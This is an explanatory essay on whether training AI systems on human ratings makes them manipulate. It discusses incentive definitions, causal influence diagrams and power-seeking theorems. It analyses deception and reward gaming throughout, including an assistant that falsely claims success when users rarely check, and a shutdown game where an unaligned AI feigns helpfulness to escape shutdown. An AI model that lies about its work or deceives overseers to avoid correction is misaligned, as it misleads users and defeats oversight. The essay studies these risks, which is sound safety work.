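# Does an incentive to influence beliefs mean that trained AI systems will manipulate?

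## What is an incentive to influence beliefs, and what counts as manipulation?

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they do and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score often comes from a person, such as a user who rates an answer, a reader who clicks on a headline, or a customer who buys a product. People's actions depend on their beliefs, so changing those beliefs can raise the score. A system scored this way has an *incentive to influence beliefs*. Some researchers expect such a system, given enough training and skill, to manipulate the people who score it. Others answer that training finds only a few of the behaviours that would score well, and that manipulation need not be among them.

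### How an assistant learns from ratings

Consider a chat assistant whose users rate its answers. The assistant is built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers first *pretrain* the network on a huge amount of text, where it learns to predict what comes next. The pretrained network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a pretrained model from Meta continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

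Much of that further training is *reinforcement learning*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The *reward* is a number that training uses to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. The *policy* is the rule, here the network itself, that determines what the system does or says in each situation. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, switching it on in a cold room brings more reward, and the policy shifts that way. The thermostat can learn this only through *exploration*, which means trying different behaviours, because reward can't reinforce a behaviour that is never tried.

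In general, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that the system earns at step $t$ when it follows the policy π. The sum covers $T$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that chance might bring. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Together $T$ and γ set the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the consequences of an action still count towards the reward that trains it. At γ = 0 an action gets credit only for its immediate reward, and the training is *myopic*. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest $J$ possible. It is a mathematical object, and it exists whether or not any training run would ever find it.

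For a chat assistant, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, developers fit a second network (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and the assistant then trains against the second network's scores. In the standard form that Lambert describes, one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode, so the horizon is a single step, though developers can also treat a long conversation as one episode. The training maximises

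$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as, and β sets how heavy the penalty is. A thermostat starts from nothing. An assistant starts with a stock of habits from human writing, and the penalty keeps it fairly close to them.

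Suppose a user asks this assistant why a spreadsheet total is wrong. The assistant can find the fault, or it can confidently give a false explanation that the user can't check. The rating depends on what the user believes about the answer, and the user may well believe either one. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and one reason it is only a proxy is that an answer can seem good without being good. The user here is the *observer*, the person or system whose beliefs the AI can affect. Raters, buyers and overseers can also be observers.

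### Present, revealed, pursued

The assistant might not give a false explanation even if doing so would earn a good rating. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "incentive". An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if the training method would teach the behaviour at above-chance rates, given enough capacity and experience. It is *pursued* if the trained system carries out the behaviour.

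Their main example is a recommender system, a program that chooses which articles to show, scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so the recommender can improve its score either by predicting better or by driving away the unpredictable readers. Krueger and colleagues regard driving readers away as a form of cheating, since the algorithm changes the task instead of solving it. But the designers specified only the score, and both methods improve it.

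The incentive to drive readers away exists whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. But if the training method doesn't account for how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience, the recommender won't learn to drive readers away, however long it trains, and the incentive stays *hidden*. Similarly, a model would score better on its final test if it had been fitted to the test questions, but developers prevent this by keeping those questions out of training.

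Suppose the developers add an outer process that runs many copies of the recommender, compares their results over longer stretches and replaces the worst copies with the best. This process picks up the effects of a changed audience, so it can reveal the incentive without changing the score. The recommender may still not act on the incentive. Working out which articles will repel which readers may be too hard, or simply improving its predictions may work better. The recommender pursues the incentive only if it actually drives away its hard-to-predict readers. Something close to this happened in a simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built.

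A system's good behaviour does not show at which stage of this scheme its incentive stopped. The training method may hide the incentive, or the system may have lacked the capacity, data or luck to respond to it, in which case a larger or longer-trained system could behave differently. Hiding an incentive also does not rule out the behaviour, which can still arise by accident. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' preferences has no incentive to preserve them either. Krueger and colleagues think this is often appropriate, because good arguments and evidence also change preferences.

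The dispute is over whether the first stage implies the third. Anyone who knows the task and the scoring rule can use a graphical test to establish that an incentive is present. Whether a particular trained system pursues that incentive also depends on how its training went.

### What counts as manipulation

Influence also differs from manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four factors: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

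Carroll and colleagues define an incentive much as Krueger and colleagues do: training creates an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour can increase the reward. In their account, an incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it, and not necessary, because manipulative behaviour has other sources. Novels and web pages contain many examples of people manipulating one another, and a language model can learn to do the same from them in pretraining, before any ratings are used. Even a network with random weights could in principle manipulate someone, though the probability is negligible. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

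In a deliberately thin sense of intent, a system intends a behaviour if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition involves no claim about consciousness or moral status. It separates a systematic pattern from a fluke, such as a misleading answer that comes up once while the system is trying things out. Several proposals for measuring intent require access to what the system predicts and values, which is not written down anywhere in a language model. A more practical proposal is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see how the system responds. If it adjusts its behaviour in ways that maintain its influence over a person, planning becomes a plausible explanation.

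Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not assent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, instead defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons and evidence that have to withstand the person's scrutiny. The two criteria can classify the same case differently. A guilt trip that its target sees through, resents and gives in to is not covert, but it works without offering a reason.

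Harm is the most awkward of the four. Changing the default on an organ-donor form greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. This bypasses deliberation, yet many would call the result good. It is also hard to say what harm should be measured against. If the baseline is what the person believed before using the system, every change looks suspect, even when a news service is keeping a reader well informed. Carroll and colleagues mention reinforcement learning systems that choose the order of a pupil's maths exercises. These systems have an incentive to change what pupils believe, and they would be useless if they did not act on that incentive.

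The tutor example shows that a system can influence beliefs without manipulating anyone. All informing changes beliefs, so an honest assistant that earns good ratings by explaining things well is acting on an incentive to influence beliefs in the full sense used by Krueger and colleagues. A workable definition of manipulation therefore has to consider how the influence operates. On such a definition, manipulation is influence on beliefs or choices that works by misleading, pressuring or exploiting the observer rather than by informing them. This leaves hard cases, such as graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but it counts the false spreadsheet explanation as manipulation and excludes the tutor.

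*Deception* is manipulation that works by causing a false belief, and it can be done with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping somebody off a plane by telling them about recent crashes that really happened. Language models also produce falsehoods through plain error, as when a model misdiagnoses the spreadsheet because it has misread the formula. Akbulut and colleagues reserve "deception" for causing false beliefs deliberately, and Carroll and colleagues find broad agreement that the deceiver must take the belief to be false. In a machine, an error should persist whether or not it is rewarded, while a deceptive answer should change once the false belief no longer brings reward. Some cases are harder to classify. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the people who rated them approved of the tone. If so, training selected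 the tone because it misled, although no single answer need involve a plan to mislead.

### Ability and propensity

A system's ability to manipulate when told to is different from its *propensity* to manipulate, which is how often it does so unasked. Akbulut and colleagues designed their study to measure such things separately. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India considered questions of public policy, finance or health, either in conversation with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or, in a control group, by reading information cards. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without those techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. They counted manipulative cues in the conversations and separately measured whether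 people's beliefs and actions had changed.

The model could produce manipulative behaviour on request, and it did change people's beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so how often a system tries to manipulate is not a reliable guide to how well it succeeds. The study's measure of propensity is also limited, because the model had a covert goal from the start even in the milder condition. The figures therefore describe how the model behaves once someone has given it a reason to steer people, whereas the dispute is about how often training would supply such a reason by itself. The claim that a system pursues an incentive is about propensity, so showing that the system can manipulate does not establish it. Good conduct by a system that lacks the ability also does not rule out that a more capable successor would pursue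 the incentive.

### The two positions

Those who expect manipulation argue that if a rating depends on what the rater believes, and changing the belief is sometimes easier than doing the work, then the best-scoring policy will sometimes change the belief. Training pushes systems towards higher scores, they reason, and more capable systems get closer to the best score available. Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF, without constraints on behaviour, probably gives a system an incentive to win its raters' approval by any means possible. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, a principal architect of RLHF, made a similar case in Toronto in November 2026. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that they called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it gives a system an incentive to score well and does not teach it to help people. Hinton added that producing answers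 people like does not ensure that a system pursues the goals its makers intended. Both think AI systems are already learning to game the grading.

The critics start from what reward does during training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward gradually shapes the network's computations, making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, without becoming the system's goal. When a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its routines for recognising and picking up trash, but the robot need not develop a desire for reward. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning arrives at the optimal policy, but they assume a degree of exploration that Turner thinks no real system will undertake, since an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Selection for high reward also doesn't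 single out systems that seek reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects. Turner was disputing the belief that trained agents will come to care about reward for its own sake. Applied to manipulation, the argument is that if an assistant never happened to mislead anyone during training, reward never strengthened the habit of misleading, and the high rating that a lie would have earned had no effect on the assistant's weights.

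## Why would the best possible policy influence what people believe?

An optimal policy uses whatever reliably raises its expected reward, which may include influencing a person's beliefs. Researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto turned this idea into a test that needs only a diagram of what the system decides, what the decision affects, and where the reward comes from.

### Causal influence diagrams

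In this drawing, called a *causal influence diagram*, a decision node stands for the system's choice, a utility node stands for its reward, and other nodes stand for everything else that matters, such as a user's belief. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the system can observe something before it chooses. For an assistant that reports on a faulty spreadsheet, arrows run from the state of the spreadsheet to the assistant's answer, from the answer to the user's belief, and from the belief to the rating.

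*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to find the variables that an optimal policy has reason to influence. An older concept, the *value of control*, covers any variable that the system would gain from setting if it could. This is too broad to be useful because it includes variables that the system's decision cannot affect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way of bringing that about.

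The narrower concept is the *instrumental control incentive*. Let $X$ be a variable such as the user's belief, $U$ the total reward, and $o$ what the system observes before it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some observation $o$ and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid o\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid o\right]$$

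The right-hand side is the policy's ordinary expected reward. The left-hand side is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had after decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the system made. In a later essay in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this with two copies of the decision. The first copy can affect the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the reward.

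Suppose the assistant repairs the spreadsheet and says so, and the pleased user gives a high rating. With the same repaired spreadsheet, the user would give a lower rating if they held the belief that a report of failure would have produced. There is therefore an instrumental control incentive on the user's belief, even though the assistant told the truth.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the reward. A reader can check for this chain by tracing the arrows.

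If the diagram has no chain, the incentive cannot exist whatever the numbers are, because either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the reward. If there is a chain, the theorem guarantees only that the incentive exists in at least one situation that fits the diagram. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing a situation in which every variable along the chain copies the one before it and every other variable is zero. Real situations have other numbers, which the diagram does not show. It has the same arrow from belief to rating whether the belief determines the rating or only slightly affects it.

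The criterion therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strengths of different incentives, and the later essay leaves measuring influence to future work. The criterion also does not distinguish true beliefs from false ones, so both the maths tutor and a swindler meet it.

The theorem can rule out an incentive to influence something only for a single decision in surroundings that do not adapt. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of actor-critic training, where one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, so no causal chain runs from its action through the state of the world to its own reward. But because the critic is learning to predict the real reward, the actor ends up choosing as if it were trying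 to control the world.

### The click-maximising recommender

Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to an algorithm that selects social media posts to maximise a user's clicks over some period. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the algorithm's decisions can influence its reward through those opinions. For example, it could make the user more emotional, if an emotional person's clicks are easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said of such an algorithm that "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". The user's earlier opinions also affect clicks, but the posts can't change them, so there is no instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

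The diagram does not include the numbers needed to tell whether outrage increases clicks. If calm users click just as often as outraged ones, the best policy would get no more clicks by upsetting anyone. A later section describes studies of such cases in simulated recommenders.

The diagram is more useful for redesigning the system. Although the designers cannot stop posts from affecting opinions, they can keep the changed opinions from affecting the reward. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for *predicted* clicks, using a separate model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't increase the reward. The algorithm still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that the user would have liked with their original opinions.

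The proposal works only if the prediction leaves out the effects of persuasion. A prediction model trained on people whom earlier posts had provoked would give high scores to posts that do well after a provocative one. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on users who have each seen a single post. They also warn more generally that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if a proxy for it is still connected to the reward and leads to the same decisions.

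RLHF can create an incentive to influence beliefs even when a reward model supplies the scores. There may be no person reading the answers during training whose beliefs they could change, but the reward model learned from the ratings of people whose beliefs the answers did change. If confident errors convinced those people, the reward model gives confident errors a high score.

### Observers who respond

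In a diagram with one decision, the user's belief follows from the message by a fixed rule. Real users adjust to what they know about the system, so *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives the human a decision and a payoff too. It studies *Nash equilibria*, pairs of policies in which each is a best response to the other.

At such an equilibrium, the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision if the human would have decided differently had the AI played a strategy worse than its best response. It has an incentive to signal a fact if this incentive to influence disappears once the human can observe the fact directly. It has an incentive to *deceive* the human about the fact if, in addition, the human acts differently than they would have after seeing it. The definition refers only to behaviour, so applying it doesn't require deciding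 what the AI believes or intends.

The paper's main example is a game about shutdown. An AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or unaligned, and only the AI observes which. The AI chooses whether to help people, and a human sees that choice before deciding whether to shut it down. The AI receives 10 if it stays on and −10 if it is shut down, plus 1 for acting according to its type or −1 for acting against it. The human receives 1 for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one running, and −1 for a mistake.

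Suppose the human shuts down any AI that does not help. An unaligned AI earns 1 − 10 = −9 if it declines to help and −1 + 10 = 9 if it helps. It therefore does better by helping, as an aligned AI does anyway, so the human never shuts either one down. If the human could see whether the AI was aligned, they would shut it down half the time. This example meets all the conditions for an incentive to deceive.

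This equilibrium is fragile. Every AI helps, so the human learns nothing from the help and expects a payoff of zero whether or not they shut the AI down. If the chance that the AI is aligned were slightly below one half, a human who understood the AI's policy would do better to shut it down even if it helped.

In another of their games, the same AI with the same reward is truthful or deceptive depending on what the human already expects. The AI is part of a nuclear command system and earns reward when the human does not launch. It can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. If the human thinks an incoming attack is more likely than not, they will launch unless they learn otherwise, so the AI's best policy is to pass on the report. When the chance of an attack is 70%, this cuts the probability of a launch from 100% to 70%. If the human thinks an attack is unlikely,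 they will launch only if something alarms them, so the best policy is to withhold the report. When the chance of an attack is 30%, this cuts the probability of a launch from 30% to zero.

Ward and colleagues define an incentive to deceive broadly. In a third example, an AI earns reward for accurate predictions about a diamond in a vault, and gives them in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. The human's belief has no effect on the AI's reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. Under their definition, the AI still has an incentive to deceive, because the human ends up less well informed than if it had answered plainly. They regard this breadth as both a strength and a weakness, and suggest separating deception that helps the AI earn reward from deception that is only a side effect. The dispute over incentives mainly concerns the first kind.

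They also prove that nobody can have an incentive to deceive people about something those people observe for themselves. In practice, observation is often partial. For example, a user may check some of an assistant's claims and accept the rest.

### An assistant that reports on its own work

A small calculation shows how much the best policy depends on how often users check the assistant's claims. Suppose an assistant fails at 40% of its tasks, can tell when it has failed, and reports success or failure to the user each time. Users approve 90% of the time when it reports success and 30% when it reports failure. They check a false claim of success with probability $c$, and a false claim they catch earns no approval.

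If the assistant reports honestly, its expected approval is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

If it always claims success, its expected approval is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.9 \times (1-c) = 0.54 + 0.36(1-c)$$

The two are equal at $c = 2/3$.

| Chance that users check a false claim | Honest reports | Always claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
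| 2/3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 9/10 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The best policy lies about every failure below two-thirds and about none above it. The causal diagram is the same in every row: the report affects belief, which affects approval.

Above the threshold, the best policy still works through the user's belief. Suppose $c = 0.9$ and a task went well. The assistant reports the success, and the user approves 90% of the time. If the user had instead held the belief that a report of failure produces, they would have approved 30% of the time. The honest assistant therefore also has an instrumental control incentive on the user's belief, and this incentive favours reporting the success. Inferring that the optimal policy deceives because it influences beliefs requires an assumption about $c$.

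The failure rate doesn't affect the threshold, because a lie after a failure earns $0.9(1-c)$ and the truth earns 0.3 however often failures happen. It does affect how much a policy of lying gains overall. With no checking, lying adds 0.24 to the average approval of an assistant that fails 40% of the time, and 0.006 to that of an assistant that fails 1% of the time. A more competent assistant gains just as much from lying after each failure, but the difference in average approval between the honest and dishonest policies would be much smaller during training.

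Developers can lower the threshold without more checking. If users approved of candid reports of failure 60% of the time instead of 30%, lying would earn more reward than honesty only when $c$ was below one-third. If a caught lie scored −1 instead of 0, the threshold would be about 0.32. Lies are also easier to catch on some tasks than on others. A user can easily see whether a program runs, but may never find out whether a summary of a long contract left out an important clause. The same assistant, trained on a single reward, could therefore do best by being honest about programs and dishonest about contracts.

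So far, users have believed every unchecked claim. Suppose instead that they know the assistant's policy, as in the games of Ward and colleagues, and that their approval rate rises linearly with their confidence in success, from 30% at no confidence to 90% at full confidence. If the assistant always claims success and nobody checks, users learn nothing from its claims and remain 60% confident. They then approve $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.66$ of the time, the same as if the assistant were honest, so constant lying gains nothing when users know about it. But if users trust the assistant, each individual lie still raises approval, because one lie hardly changes the assistant's reputation.

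### From optimal policies to trained ones

These results concern policies that training may never produce. Two theoretical papers try to cover other policies, but they are about power-seeking (a tendency to stay in operation and keep many options open), not beliefs.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace the assumption that the policy is optimal with the assumption that the training process is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect the resulting behaviour from one set of outcomes to another. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when Pac-Man dies to a nearby ghost, reaches a cherry, or reaches an apple. If an assignment of values to these outcomes ranks death highest, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's produces an assignment under which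 survival is best. So for every assignment that favours dying, there are two that favour staying alive.

Their general theorem compares a small set of outcomes $A$ with a larger set $B$. Suppose every setting that makes the system favour $A$ can be rearranged in $n$ distinct ways to make it favour $B$, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then, within any family of rearranged settings, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. The system need not be optimal. The theorem covers an agent that picks its final outcome at random and one that tries some actions and repeats the most rewarding, but not one that always does the same thing.

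It also fails for systems that explore badly, as Turner and Tadepalli show with another video game, Montezuma's Revenge. An early deep learning method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards beyond that room could not affect what it learned. Changing the rewards can redirect a method that explores the whole level. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect this way. They extend the argument to dangerous real-world agents by supposing that different rewards would instil different internal goals, a step they label speculation.

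Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address that step in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a trained agent has learned a goal, which may differ from the reward its designers chose. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They then assume that training is equally likely to pick any of these goals, and put the agent in a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown.

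The proof swaps rewards between states that training never visited. The agent can enter the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If a goal still makes shutdown the best choice, it must assign more reward to shutdown than to any of those states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one such state produces a goal under which the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on. If there are $n$ states to swap with, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least nine-tenths.

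The proof assumes a long horizon, because repeat visits have to matter, and a new situation from which the agent cannot return to any state it saw in training. It therefore does not cover an assistant whose training rewards each answer separately.

Applying either theorem to beliefs takes a further argument. Both theorems count outcomes, and they rely on the fact that avoiding shutdown leads to many outcomes while accepting it leads to only one. The argument for beliefs would have to show that the system can reach some outcomes only by misleading someone, and that these outnumber the outcomes an honest system can reach. This is plausible where an overseer's belief determines whether the system keeps running, as in the shutdown game. An agent with almost any long-term goal then has a reason to keep the overseer's trust, though a trustworthy agent can do that honestly. It is much less plausible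 for everyday ratings. If a user hears that the spreadsheet is still broken, they give a lower rating and ask again, and the system loses hardly any options.

Whether the best possible policy lies depends on which answers the actual reward favours. For a rated assistant, the developers chose approval as the reward, and below the checking threshold a lie earns more approval than the truth. A cruder argument would be that any question has one true answer and many false ones, so most possible rewards favour a false one. That argument would wrongly imply that every flexible system lies about everything, and it isn't needed when the actual reward is known.

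### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case against such theorems. He begins with Nick Bostrom's claim that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that the means would help (Goal Realization) from the claim that agents will pursue them (Goal Pursuit). He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds the same inference from usefulness to pursuit in many later statements of Bostrom's thesis.

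This distinction matches the one between an incentive that exists and an incentive that a system pursues. A false report would raise the rating, which is a matter of Goal Realization. Whether the assistant makes the false report depends on what else it learned in training.

Thorstad then raises five objections. First, he argues that many of the theorems don't establish what the alarming conclusion requires. For example, they show that agents prefer to keep their options open, not that they are driven to disempower humanity. Second, the theorems assume agents clever enough to defeat humanity, but model them with methods too simple for human thought. Third, they assume almost nothing about the designers, who exercise judgement. Fourth, some of the threats have easy technical fixes. Fifth, the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation, which real systems might have.

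His discussion of fixes includes a thought experiment called the Dreamland Problem. In a 2021 theorem by Turner and others, on which the later papers build, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. The thought experiment replaces that state with a huge network of harmless ones, which the agent can move between but never leave. By the logic of the theorem, most agents should choose Dreamland. If they would, the threat is easy to remove. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland is really just shutdown, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

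He gives an example about moral motivation that applies directly to the count of false answers. An agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the correct moral values of these actions would favor another action over helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to attack her.

Some of Thorstad's objections apply to beliefs better than others. His objection about designers is much weaker here, because the designers of an assistant trained on ratings chose the reward that causes the trouble. The strength of his objection about fixes depends on the task, because checking two-thirds of false claims is feasible for computer code but perhaps hopeless for medical or legal advice. His objection about morality does apply, but it supports less than it may seem to, because a model can represent the reasons against lying perfectly well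 while its training rewards lies that nobody catches. Thorstad treats understanding and motivation separately, and holds that anyone who predicts bad motivation has to argue for it.

Other philosophers reach similarly mixed verdicts. In Thorstad's summary, Dmitri Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few tendencies follow: to preserve options, to preserve current goals, and to leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the convergence thesis, but reads Gallow as showing only that random desires make certain choices somewhat more likely, and concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two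 options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney makes a partial exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

### Is a learned goal a random draw?

Krakovna and Kramar's argument depends most on the assumption that a trained agent's goal is drawn at random from the set of goals that fit its training rewards. They call this a simplification and want later work to test it. Their own example, the video game CoinRun, gives a reason to doubt it. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end both fit the training rewards. So do countless stranger goals, such as reaching the coin in familiar levels and standing still in all others, because the formal definition of the set doesn't limit what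 a goal values in states that training never visited. If the goal had been drawn uniformly from this set, running to the end of a new level would have been a remarkable coincidence. The agent appears instead to have learned something simple that had always accompanied reward.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that its conclusion may hold even if goals aren't random, because agents will still tend to avoid shutdown if most of the simple goals that training tends to instil are easier to achieve by staying on. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on which goals a particular training process favours, rather than on a count of all possible goals. We can't determine that from a theorem about rearrangements.

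An assistant trained on user ratings can earn approval by pursuing either of two simple goals: making the task succeed, or making the user think it succeeded. The goals differ only when the user is wrong about whether the task succeeded. If the assistant made many false claims of success during training and users failed to catch them, then reward favoured the second goal. If it never tried such a claim, its rewards were the same under both goals.

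## Why might training never find the manipulative policy?

Reward cannot strengthen a lie the assistant never tells. So whether training teaches the rated assistant to claim success after a failure depends on how likely it is to make that claim before being rewarded for it. Turner drew a general conclusion from this in *Reward is not the optimization target* and has since revised part of it.

### What reward does to a policy

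The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for RLHF. These methods adjust only the probabilities of actions that the system has taken, and have no component that predicts the reward for an untried action.

Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The pleasure strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the shop was nearby and taking out a wallet. It would strengthen thoughts about pleasure itself only if the person had been having them. Similarly, the trash-collecting robot may eventually work out that pressing its trainer's reward button would make it more inclined to press buttons. But training has strengthened only its routines for collecting trash, which give it no reason to press the button.

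Some reinforcement learning methods are proven to arrive at the optimal policy. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how much reward each situation can lead to, and repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that come before it. If a drug on the other side of the world carried an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the learner's current situation in the table, and the learner would set off to take it. People also learn from reward, yet they don't cross the world for a drug they have never tried. Policy-gradient methods are like people in this respect, because a reward that the system never receives doesn't change its weights.

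Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing a system that pursues reward by any means, just as evolution selected for spreading genes but humans mostly don't pursue that above all else. And if an assistant earned all its high ratings by repairing spreadsheets and saying so, training selected for repairing spreadsheets as strongly as for high ratings.

Turner's simple precaution against accidents is to keep the button out of the robot's reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. Developers can't keep lies out of an assistant's reach in the same way, because a false "I've fixed it" uses the same words the assistant already says after every success.

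### How long a rare lie takes to catch on

Suppose the assistant has just failed a task and its users never check. A false claim of success earns 0.9 on average and an honest report earns 0.3, so lying gains 0.6. Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant lies, and let one adjustable number θ set that chance through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which turns any number into a probability. The expected reward is $0.3 + 0.6p$, and training moves θ in proportion to its slope:

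$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(0.3 + 0.6p\right) = 0.6\,p(1-p)$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula of this kind. Each action's parameter changes by the action's probability multiplied by how much better than average the action is. A rare action therefore gains slowly, however good it is. A given change in θ also has less effect on $p$ when $p$ is small, so near zero $p$ grows by only about $0.6p^2$ per step. The number of steps before lying becomes common is roughly $1/(0.6p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the starting chance, so a lie that starts out a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long.

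| Starting chance of lying | Steps until the assistant lies half the time | Expected lies in 100,000 failed tasks, at the starting chance | Chance that those tasks contain no lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 180 | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 17,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.7 million | 0.1 | about 90% |

The step counts assume a learning rate of 1 and an exact gradient, which averages over every answer the assistant might give. A real training run must estimate the gradient from the answers the assistant actually gave. An assistant that fails 40% of the time will fail about 100,000 of 250,000 tasks. If its starting chance of lying on a failed task is one in a million, the probability that those 100,000 failures contain no lie is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.90$. In about nine out of ten such runs, then, the 0.6 that a lie would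 have gained has no effect on the assistant.

Developers run into the same problem when they want a model to learn something. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task so hard that the model failed every attempt. Every attempt received the same reward, so training had nothing to reinforce, and the reward curve stayed flat from the first step. The developers concluded that reinforcement learning can "only amplify what the model already does sometimes". They now choose tasks at which the model already succeeds occasionally.

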